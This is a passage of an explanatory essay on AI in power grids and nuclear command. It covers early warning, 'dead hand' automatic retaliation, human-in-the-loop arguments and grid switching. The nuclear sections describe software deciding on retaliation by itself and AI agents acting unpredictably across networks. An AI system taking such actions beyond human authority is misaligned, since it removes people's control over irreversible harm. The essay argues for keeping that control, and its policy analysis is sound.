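# AI in critical infrastructure and nuclear command: the arguments, the evidence and the reliability required

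## The systems, the roles and where AI stands in them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger many people or halt essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, aircraft, software and command posts through which a state's leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Both have used automatic equipment for decades. Operators, armed forces and governments now have to decide whether artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems should only monitor, advise human decision-makers, or act by itself.

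A single wrong action can do irreversible harm in both critical infrastructure and nuclear command, but the two are otherwise rather different. A power company can try new software on one substation and switch it off if it causes problems. A missile-warning centre can run new software alongside the old, but it has no real nuclear attacks to test it on, and much of the equipment is secret.

### A control room and the equipment under it

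Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as valves, breakers and turbines. A wrong command in OT may therefore cause physical damage, such as burning out a transformer.

In a regional power grid, instruments at each substation measure voltage, current and the position of the breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines. Every few seconds, a network carries those readings to a control room, where software combines them into an estimate of the state of the whole grid and keeps calculating what would happen if any one line or power station failed. Operators watch the results. If the loss of one line would overload another, an operator can ask a power station to change its output, or use a keyboard to open a breaker many kilometres away.

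Machines already control parts of the power grid without waiting for an operator. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so a program adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds. When lightning causes a short circuit, a protective relay in the substation opens the breaker in roughly a tenth of a second, before anyone could read the alarm. The dispute is about which further jobs to automate, and with what kind of software.

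### From a missile warning to a launch crew

The American NC3 system has the fullest public description. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems, many dating from the Cold War. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the requirement on all of them as "always/never": a president's order must always get through, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. The two requirements are in tension because an extra check that makes a wrongful launch less likely can also stop or delay a genuine order.

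If a long-range missile lifts off in Asia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Software compares the signal with the known marks of a launch and generates an alert if the reading passes a preset threshold. Later, as the missile coasts through space, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain track it. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the satellite and radar data. Its designers follow a rule they call dual phenomenology, under which an assessment should draw on two independent sources that use different physical principles, here heat and radar reflection, so that one kind of fault cannot produce both signals. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, put the rule more strictly and write that no alert goes out until two independent sensor systems have detected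 the threat. Even so, a satellite can detect the engines before the missile comes into a radar's view, so the earliest evidence comes only from infrared sensors.

Software then computes the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time left, and checks the track against intelligence databases. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon judge whether the warning is genuine. If they think it may be, they bring senior commanders and eventually the president into a secure conference call. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), the president would have tens of minutes at best, and possibly much less.

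The president hears the options, proves his or her identity with a code, and may then order a strike or decline to. Staff turn an order into a short coded instruction, called an emergency action message, which goes out by land line, satellite, relay aircraft and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews check that the message is authentic. In a missile silo complex, two officers must then turn their keys together.

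Several of these steps are already automatic, though none of the systems involved makes the decision to launch. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that assess threats, systems that report which forces are ready, software that lays out options in the command centres, and programs that compose the coded message once a person has decided.

The authority to command is separate from the equipment that carries commands, though the two are often confused. The president alone has authority over American nuclear weapons. By law, the general chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defence and on to the commanders of the forces. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, is outside that chain. Admiral Richard Correll explained in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll,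 USN* that the chairman transmits communications between the president and the commanders but commands no force. Satellites, radars and message software also carry information up and orders down without holding any authority. When officials promise that a human will always decide, they are speaking about authority. A fault in the equipment can change what the president believes is happening, or what the crews receive, even while the president's authority remains formally intact.

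### Four roles for software

The possible uses of AI can be grouped into four roles, ranked by how much can happen before a person agrees to it.

| Role | What the software does | Where the person stands | On a power grid | In NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects and reports | In the loop | Flags a line near its heat limit | Flags a possible launch |
| Advising | Ranks or proposes options | In the loop | Proposes a switching plan | Lays out responses for commanders |
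| Acting under supervision | Acts while a person watches and can stop it | On the loop | Adjusts power stations every few seconds | Could choose the route for a message |
| Acting alone | Acts with no chance for a person to intervene in time | Out of the loop | Trips a line after a short circuit | Would launch without an order |

A human is in the loop if the system cannot take the action until a person authorises it, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Whether a supervisor is on the loop or out of it depends partly on how much time they have to intervene, since someone with half a second to press a stop button is effectively out of it.

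The ladder describes single tasks, and one product can occupy several rungs. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published a notice titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), asking companies for software to merge data on space and missile threats. It asked for alerts that can feed an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow, and for data to be displayed within five seconds of its arrival. The same alert could therefore inform an officer in one command post and trigger another machine elsewhere. The notice does not mention nuclear command.

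The risk of using AI for monitoring depends on who else is checking the data, even though monitoring looks like the least dangerous role. If software discards nine in ten sensor tracks as clutter, officers still have authority over the decision, but they make it using only the tracks that remain.

### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for at least three kinds of program, which fail in different ways.

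Fixed-rule automation follows rules written by its programmers, such as raising an alert when a heat reading exceeds a set value and the track has a certain shape. Engineers can read the rules and work out beforehand what the program will do. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) places missile early warning in this category, with rules identifying the launch and its trajectory and human operators validating the result. It adds that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent and predictable.

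A trained classifier gets its rule from examples. Developers give it many correctly labelled sensor tracks, and a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. A trained controller learns in a similar way, but its output is an action, such as a valve setting. Once training has finished, a classifier can be "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so the word does not really separate trained programs from fixed rules, though engineers sometimes use it that way. Even when a trained classifier is deterministic, nobody can tell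 from its internal numbers what it will do with an input unlike any of its examples.

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. They can summarise reports, draft options or write code without special training for each task. They usually choose among likely words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Their mistakes are written in the same confident prose as their correct answers.

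Even specialists mix up these categories. Mishra and Reiner start from the premise that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, which is true if rule-based programs count as AI. They also class expert systems, programs that apply a stored body of specialist knowledge, as deterministic, but later describe them as using machine learning and improving with experience. The confusion matters because evidence about one kind of system is weak evidence about another. Decades of service from rule-based warning systems are little guide to how a trained classifier would perform, and a filter on radar data may work well even if a language model has tested badly.

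All three can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false positive) or fail to raise one when something is (a false negative). Lowering a given detector's alarm threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it does not flag, so a human in the loop is not automatically an independent check.

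### Where AI stood in late 2026

AI already runs some equipment in civilian infrastructure. There is less public evidence on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and most of it consists of statements by American officers about what they want.

General Anthony Cotton led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, until late 2025. He wanted AI mainly to speed up staff work. He said that if a president asked how to carry out a plan, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted help with intelligence data and with knowing the status of his forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports that he ruled out letting AI make the decisions and called for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect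 integration" of AI into nuclear decisions.

Air Force and Space Force officers described specific uses for AI at a 2025 conference that TWZ attended. Colonel Ryan Rose spoke of predicting maintenance needs and spotting trends in cybersecurity. Major General Ty Neuman wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred routes an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop to check that the data were right, since AI is only as good as its data. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if there is too much traffic for a person to judge the routes, it is not obvious how a person would catch corrupted data moving through them at the same speed.

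Official US statements on nuclear forces have given AI more prominence since 2018. The Pentagon's nuclear policy review that year did not mention AI directly, whereas in its 2025 statement to Congress STRATCOM devoted a section to AI and, as Saltini and colleagues note, called it central to modernising NC3. In August 2026 Correll, who had taken over the command in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), named the integration of AI among the current modernisation efforts, according to Salem's trade newsletter article *STRATCOM*. The modernisation programme provides both funding and an opportunity to integrate AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034.

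Fielded systems are harder to find. NORAD's Pathfinder tool merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The Air Force wants a single AI interface to its Minuteman III maintenance records, which are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026). Early warning is still semi-automated and relies on human operators to interpret incoming data, according to Agahi (November 2026).

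This fits what Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June. They said nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some efforts continue, for instance in NC3 cybersecurity. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an essay published in The New Republic the same month, takes a darker view. It argues from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting an enemy's launch and disabling the weapons first.

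Contracts and statements are better evidence of intentions than of working systems, so Scharre and Depp's reading seems safer for nuclear command itself. But the two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. An AI tool that the Pentagon buys for ordinary intelligence analysis may therefore supply some of the information used in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody decided to put AI into NC3. This is presumably what Cotton meant by indirect integration, and a count of "nuclear AI" programmes would miss it.

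The open literature on other nuclear states describes how their command is organised better than it describes the software they use. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to work around, which Saltini and colleagues think allows it to add new technology quickly. India and Pakistan concentrate command near their political centres, with fewer backup facilities. These descriptions do not establish what AI any of these states uses. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not show what software analyses the warning data.

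Secrecy limits the American account too. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that they have inferred where AI is or could be in use. Some of these inferences are weak. For example, they think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. But the companies describe those projects as research and evaluation of what the models know about nuclear matters, which does not show that AI is being integrated into command systems. The Pentagon does not publish the thresholds that trigger a missile alert, the current error rates of its warning software, or a list of the trained models that feed it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a machine-learning program already contributes to the assessment that would reach a president.

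## The argument over AI in nuclear command

Few people who write about nuclear command want software to order a launch. Arguments for AI mostly concern warning, advice and speed, while arguments against it mostly concern how these affect the person who still gives the order. A 2019 American proposal went much further, and several later arguments rest on weaker versions of its premises.

### Retaliation decided in advance

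Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States may need an automated system for responding to a nuclear attack. They argued that deterrence lasts only while an enemy believes the president can detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order in time. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach America. Land-based missiles cut that to about thirty minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about fifteen. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at around five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes, and a stealthy cruise missile might arrive undetected and hit the command posts first. They concluded that if the president would not have time to decide during an attack, the president should approve responses in advance. Software would then detect the attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces.

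"Dead hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating even if the leadership was dead. The American version would also assess the incoming attack and fit the response to it. Five years later, the same two writers described how this might work, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In peacetime, a newly elected president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the warning and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy so. It would then match any attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response by itself.

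Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this gives AI no decision-making authority, since the president has already made the choices. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, likewise writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that no serious proposal would entrust a computer with the decision to launch. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the automatic mode. Software would decide whether an attack was happening, which is the judgement everything else depends on, and would also decide which scenario the attack most resembled.

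The United States already has a way to guarantee retaliation. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the mainland cannot reach them. They could retaliate long after the first warheads had landed, so nobody has to decide in six minutes. He also listed cheaper ways to address the worry that no order would get through: mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, or a letter of last resort, which tells a submarine's captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, reaches the same conclusion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, arguing that the United States has planned at length for the loss of its leaders and that removing the human decision would add substantial risk for little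 benefit.

O'Brien also disputed the claim that warning time is shrinking. He expected a hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide to its target, to leave more time because it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) contends that such weapons steer around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them, leaving less than ten minutes. The two estimates seem to be based on different sensors. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket at launch, but the vehicle then flies low, leaving a longer gap before radar could supply the confirmation that dual phenomenology requires. During that gap, an automatic system would have no better evidence than the president.

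Lowther and McGiffin considered relying on forces that can survive an attack and then retaliate. They objected that this would overturn the existing modernisation plan and mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But automatic retaliation also begins only after the enemy has fired, so it would save those people only by deterring the attack, which is also the purpose of the submarines. Their 2019 article is more tentative than its title suggests. They accept that AI might help only a little, and they say that America's choice of remedy is not their main concern.

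The other objection is that a mistaken retaliation cannot be undone. Lowther and McGiffin answer that several algorithms of different design would have to agree before a warning went forward, and any disagreement would bring in a person. This protects well against a flaw in one algorithm, but not against a false input that reaches all of them. Lin gives the example of a training tape that ended up in a working American warning computer in 1979. A realistic tape contains every sensor signal that a real attack would produce, so he thinks an AI combining those signals would almost certainly have reported an attack. Several algorithms reading the same tape would have agreed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards. The president would also switch the system to automatic during a crisis, when O'Brien expects an enemy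 to feed false data to American sensors and attack the links that carry the real data.

### Better warning, and what happens to the time it saves

The argument for AI in early warning has more support, including from people who reject the dead hand. Satellites, radars and intelligence agencies collect more data than analysts can review. Software can combine the data faster and perhaps more accurately. A president would then get earlier warnings, fewer false alarms and more time to think. McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout NC3, but that the president must keep the decision to use the weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior arms control official, said in the same conversation that even a few minutes matter a lot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists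 extra time for decision-makers among the stabilising effects of AI.

O'Brien gives the best historical example. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the ship had probably delivered. With software that matched the photographs, they might have known. But the intelligence was gathered over weeks, so the case is weaker evidence about what AI could do in the minutes after a missile alert.

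Jack Shanahan, a general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubts that leaders would get to keep the time that AI saved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he accepts that AI may improve early warning but judges that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He quotes Cotton telling the Senate that the aim was to "enable and accelerate decision-making", which is a different goal from giving a president longer to think.

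Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends on what sets their deadline. Once missiles are in flight, their arrival time sets it, so software that confirms an attack two minutes sooner leaves two more minutes for deliberation, unless staff use them for something else. In a conventional war or a tense standoff, there is no fixed deadline. Each side moves when it is ready, and if both prepare their moves faster, both have less time to work out what the other is doing. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses this kind of machine-speed conflict in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) and sees particular danger for states whose nuclear forces might not survive a first strike. The argument that AI gives leaders more time is therefore stronger for the final half-hour than for the days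 or weeks before it.

The other difficulty is a lack of training data. Nobody has examples of a nuclear war, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that there is little data even on nuclear crises, each of which depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals. Horowitz notes that nuclear applications rely instead on simulated data, which includes only what the simulation's designers thought of.

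Lowther and McGiffin reply in War on the Rocks that existing sensors collect abundant data for training algorithms on narrow tasks. Their reply is reasonable for sufficiently narrow tasks, such as recognising a launch. Rockets take off regularly, for tests and to carry satellites, so developers can train a classifier on those launches and check its answers. They cannot do the same for judging whether a launch is the start of an attack, because the examples include no genuine attacks. The objection about rare events is therefore strong against software that assesses intentions but fairly weak against software that detects rocket exhaust.

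### Human error and human doubt

Supporters of automation can also point to the limits of human judgment under the present arrangements. According to Lowther and McGiffin, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the facts, review the options and choose, possibly while moving to a bunker or an aircraft, and without ever having practised, because presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. People reason badly under such pressure. AI Frontiers describes a tendency for leaders to fix on the first ideas raised, and notes that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its frantic first days. Software does not panic or tire, so supporters argue that if human weakness is the main source of danger, moving work from people to software should reduce that danger.

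But people who can misread an instrument can also suspect that it is wrong. In Lin's example of the training tape, only someone able to look beyond the sensor data could recognise the alarm as false. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025) credits the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis to President Kennedy's restraint and his advisers, and expresses doubt that AI could reproduce either. Vaddi thinks leaders in every nuclear state have had very strong reasons to avoid using the weapons, and he has seen no sign of AI changing that reluctance.

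Kennedy had days to decide, and he used them to discard bad ideas. His example supports giving people time, but it is weak evidence of how well a president would decide in six minutes. The famous stories of officers who refused to believe an alarm all involve false alarms, so they cannot show how often a sceptical officer would dismiss a real attack. Vaddi adds that nuclear states have since worked to ensure that safety does not depend on one person refusing to turn a key.

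For a country with submarines at sea, human hesitation is worth keeping even if it is sometimes wrong. Doubting a warning of a real attack would only delay retaliation, because the submarines could still launch later, while a mistaken launch may lead to the country's destruction. Hesitation is much riskier for a country that could lose its whole nuclear force within minutes.

Much of what Lowther and McGiffin propose to address the president's lack of preparation does not need AI. A president could join the exercises, study the options in peacetime and write down preferences. During an attack, the software would add a way to find the closest match among the president's earlier choices. That may help a frightened person think, or it may make an option already labelled as the president's own very hard to reject.

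### Rivalry, and a force that only has to survive

*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a Politico article reposted by Kritik Bakış, reports a common view among AI experts and strategists that Moscow and Beijing already use AI in their command systems, and that the United States must do the same because a state that falls behind its rivals is in danger. Lowther and McGiffin make a similar case, based on what they regard as a widening gap in arsenals and command systems.

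There is little public evidence that rivals are ahead in putting AI into nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal nuclear decision procedures, though he expected AI to enter the systems around them. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though a secret programme might not appear in such documents.

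Even if the premise is true, being behind is dangerous only if relative position matters, and it matters less in nuclear retaliation than in most contests. AI Frontiers points out that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against roughly 3,700. Deterrence depends on whether enough weapons would survive an attack to make it not worth launching. Similarly, a state whose submarines would survive an attack gains little by deciding faster than its enemy.

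McGuire argues that Russia automated its dead hand because its leaders had less trust that their people would carry out a launch order, especially after an attack had killed the leadership. He says Russia was not seeking an advantage that others now lack. American commanders are confident that their own people would carry out the order, so he sees no "dead hand gap" to close.

The rivalry argument is much stronger when AI threatens the survival of a state's nuclear forces. Software that found faint patterns in data from satellites and undersea sensors could help an enemy locate submarines or mobile launchers. Lin, Shanahan and the Federation of American Scientists regard this as potentially destabilising, and it could happen without AI in any state's command system. Experts disagree about how near it is. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and thinks that nobody can count on hiding vessels hundreds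 of feet long over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think that submarines will become easy to find soon, but says that even a ten per cent increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its forces. If McGuire is right, a state has good reason to use AI to learn how visible its submarines are and how to hide them better. Launching faster would be a poor substitute, because the state would then be relying on early warning when an error mattered most.

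Some nuclear forces are also meant to do more than survive. Vaddi explains that American strategy includes threatening an enemy's nuclear weapons, so the United States would want the best tools for finding them and would be reluctant to give those tools up. For that purpose, relative position does matter, and each side's gain makes the other less secure. Lin doubts that a treaty could restrain the competition. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but inspectors would need to see the code actually running on a computer to know what it does, and a determined state could disguise that code. A government whose forces can survive an attack can keep software out of its own launch decision without waiting for such a treaty.

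### If AI judged better than people

All the objections so far might weaken as the technology improves. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, made this point to Vaddi by comparing AI with Waymo's self-driving taxis. He said he would choose a Waymo over an average human driver every time, and he expected AI to surpass people at much intelligence and targeting work within five or ten years. Extended to the launch decision, the argument would be that AI will eventually make fewer grave mistakes than people, that the job should go to whichever makes fewer, and that a human veto would then only reintroduce mistakes.

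Part of the argument concerns accuracy. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments should judge command systems by measured safety, whether or not a person is in the loop. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear regulators, who illustrate it with a skydiving rule that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify a rip-cord or an automatic device. For nuclear command, they suggest, as an example, limiting the probability of an accidental launch to 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

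To find out whether a design meets the limit, analysts would draw an event tree. Suppose that an AI model reports missiles that do not exist. Other systems may correct the report automatically. If they fail, operators may catch the error by checking the original sensor data. If they fail too, a false threat goes up the chain with a recommendation to strike. The risk from this one starting point is

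frequency of the false report × chance that automatic correction fails × chance that the operators miss it,

where each chance assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed. Analysts would add up the results for all the starting points and compare the total with the limit. A human check is one factor in the product. Operators who accept nearly everything that the machine reports have a chance of failure close to one, and multiplying by one changes nothing. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify, and that governments may find the whole calculation infeasible or the lowest achievable risk still too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even so, because it would expose how little a bare promise of human control guarantees.

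The comparison with taxis fails because nobody can collect the same kind of evidence for nuclear command. A taxi company can count crashes over millions of miles, but nobody can count wrongful nuclear retaliations in the same way. There is also no set of correct answers for judging whether a president *should* retaliate. Tests could show that AI recognises launches better than officers do, but it is difficult to see what would show that it makes better decisions about nuclear war.

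A human veto would still be useful even if the machine were proven more accurate. Because a veto can stop a launch but cannot start one, someone who is less accurate than the machine overall can still reduce mistaken launches, as long as they sometimes notice an error it has missed. They will also sometimes block or delay a justified launch. A state whose forces can survive an attack can order that launch later, so the veto does it little harm. The "eventually" argument is more persuasive for a state that must use its weapons at once or lose them, but such a state might do better to change its weapons.

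The rest of the dispute is about legitimacy and responsibility, and making AI more reliable cannot settle it. Vaddi replied to Schneider that using nuclear weapons is inherently a political decision. A president weighs what the war is for, how the other country's people will respond and what his or her own country will bear. If only cold analysis mattered, he said, governments could have fed the war plan into a computer long ago. A better instrument deserves more trust on the factual question of whether missiles are coming, but whether to kill millions of people in return is a choice that American law gives to one elected person.

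O'Brien quotes a 1970s IBM training document that said a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. *AI In The Line Of Fire* makes a related point using the "responsibility gap", a term from the philosophy of autonomous weapons. A gap arises when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, because no person chose the act or could have foreseen it. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist, but the article concludes that, either way, people must remain accountable as the ultimate decision-makers.

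A supporter of the dead hand could reply that there would be no gap in responsibility, because a president who selected the responses in peacetime and switched the system on would be fully responsible for what followed. That president would be to blame, but blame would matter very little after a nuclear war. Responsibility is useful beforehand, because it gives the person who will have to answer for a decision a reason to hesitate over the case in front of them. A president choosing a response to an imagined attack, months earlier, would not hesitate in the same way.

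Some statements in this debate sound like claims about legitimacy but are forecasts about what machines will be able to do. Shanahan writes that machines cannot replicate common sense, causal reasoning or moral judgement. Future systems could replicate at least some of these, and anyone who had justified the human veto on the grounds that machines lack them would then have to give it up. Lin, more carefully, thinks nuclear decisions need wisdom, compassion and mercy, but says it is uncertain whether only people will always be able to show them, and expects this to remain so for the foreseeable future. The political argument is stronger because it would still apply to a machine that was never wrong about the facts.

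McGuire limits the principle to the first use of nuclear weapons. He says nothing is guaranteed after that, and he expects delegated decisions and a good deal of AI, perhaps including in some later decisions to use the weapons.

### Judging one application at a time

Lin's answer to these disputes is to stop asking about AI in nuclear command as a whole. Completing a word in an officer's report and recommending a nuclear strike are both applications of AI, and no single verdict fits both. He gives six conditions, each of which makes an application less risky:

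- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies are already pursuing something similar, so there is experience to draw on;
- people have enough time to review the output;
- someone can check the output against a clear truth;
- the rest of the system can carry on competently without the AI;
- some independent mechanism can prevent the worst result of a failure.

The table applies these conditions to three cases. Lin discusses maintenance in these terms himself; the other two columns extend his reasoning.

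| Condition | Predicting which missile parts will fail | Assessing whether an attack is under way | Automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Commercial equivalent | Yes | For combining sensor data, not for judging intent | No |
| Time for review | Yes | Minutes | None |
| Clear truth to check against | Yes, by inspecting the part | For a launch, yes; for an attack, no | No |
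| Works without the AI | Yes | If the older system stays in use | No |
| Worst result preventable | Yes | If officers can still reject the warning | Only if someone could disable missiles in flight |

Several answers in the middle column depend on how engineers and commanders set the system up. Keeping the old warning software running and giving officers the raw data would make a doubtful application more defensible. Lin also sees AI uses that could strengthen human control, such as alerting a human reviewer to concerns about people with access to nuclear weapons, or recognising authorised staff by the way they walk.

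Lin says that the six conditions have no common scale, but he also advises that an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. This advice partly contradicts his first point, because counting the conditions gives each one equal weight. An application could meet five and still be unacceptable if the sixth is the ability to prevent a catastrophe. The list is more useful for finding what a proposal lacks than for ranking proposals. It also covers applications one at a time, although the output of one often becomes the input of another.

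### What commanders believe

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) told an audience in Washington in September that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf and shapes what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. He described a danger he called "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The phrase suggests a wider problem than misplaced trust in one output, in which software supplies so much of an officer's information that the officer has nothing independent to check it against.

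His 2025 article describes four ways this could happen. Errors could spread from one AI model to another inside the nuclear command system. AI in intelligence and conventional weapons systems, the indirect integration that Cotton wanted studied, could influence nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. Staff could use a language model for an unrelated assessment whose conclusions then enter nuclear planning without attribution. And AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across networks with little supervision, could behave in ways nobody predicted. An enemy could add to these risks with forged recordings of leaders or corrupted data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, so one side might mistake a cyberattack on the conventional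 part for an attack on its nuclear forces.

All of this is compatible with a promise to keep a human in the loop. In a fully automated warning chain that Lin describes, the leader still decides, but only with information the software provided.

Sceptics can answer that leaders have always relied on other people's summaries of the world, some of them badly wrong. McGuire sees little in AI-made misinformation that is specific to nuclear weapons, and notes that AI can also detect falsehoods. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* agrees with Shanahan that the important change is in how people think, but is more hopeful that machines will help people reason differently about escalation and bargaining under extreme uncertainty. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* also argues that the Pentagon should adopt language models for support work but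 not cede the decision to a computer.

AI may make the summaries less independent. Two agencies with different analysts can make different mistakes, and a leader who sees them disagree can tell that something is uncertain. If both rely on the same model, they may make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. Shanahan does not claim to have measured how often this happens, and he says no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He asks governments to map where AI enters the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers. He also asks them to require disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, has contributed to an assessment supporting nuclear options, so a president would at least know which reports came from the same source.

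## The argument over AI in critical infrastructure

Machines already act alone in parts of the power grid, and few people object. The dispute over civilian infrastructure is about whether to give more of these jobs to software that has learned its behaviour from data. Supporters argue that modern grids need more decisions than people can make, that this software can spot failing equipment early, and that attackers who use AI may outpace human defenders.

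### More decisions than operators can make

Grid operators once dealt mainly with large power stations whose output they could set. They now also deal with household batteries, wind and solar farms whose output depends on the weather, and data centres whose owners want a connection quickly. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in 2022, partly because of data overload and the growing mental load on operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, argues that learned models could give control-room staff recommendations quickly enough to help in critical moments.

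Congestion, for example, occurs when more power would flow along a line than it can safely carry. Operators usually respond by paying a power station on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and another on the other side to produce more. Congestion cost Germany about €2.774 billion in 2024, according to *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025). New lines would reduce congestion, but they take years to build.

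Switching is often cheaper. At a substation, lines and generators connect to thick metal bars known as busbars, and there are often two to choose from. Moving some lines to the second bar and separating the two changes the path of the current, which can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. The difficulty is the number of choices. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) used a test grid with 186 lines, 62 generators, 91 loads (points where customers draw power) and 7 storage units. Each line has two ends, and each end, generator, load or storage unit can go on either bar, so the upper limit on the number of arrangements is

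2^(2 × 186 + 62 + 91 + 7) = 2^532,

or roughly 10^160. Most of these would be useless or unsafe, but no computer could check them all. A trained program can learn from simulations which changes tend to help, and search among those.

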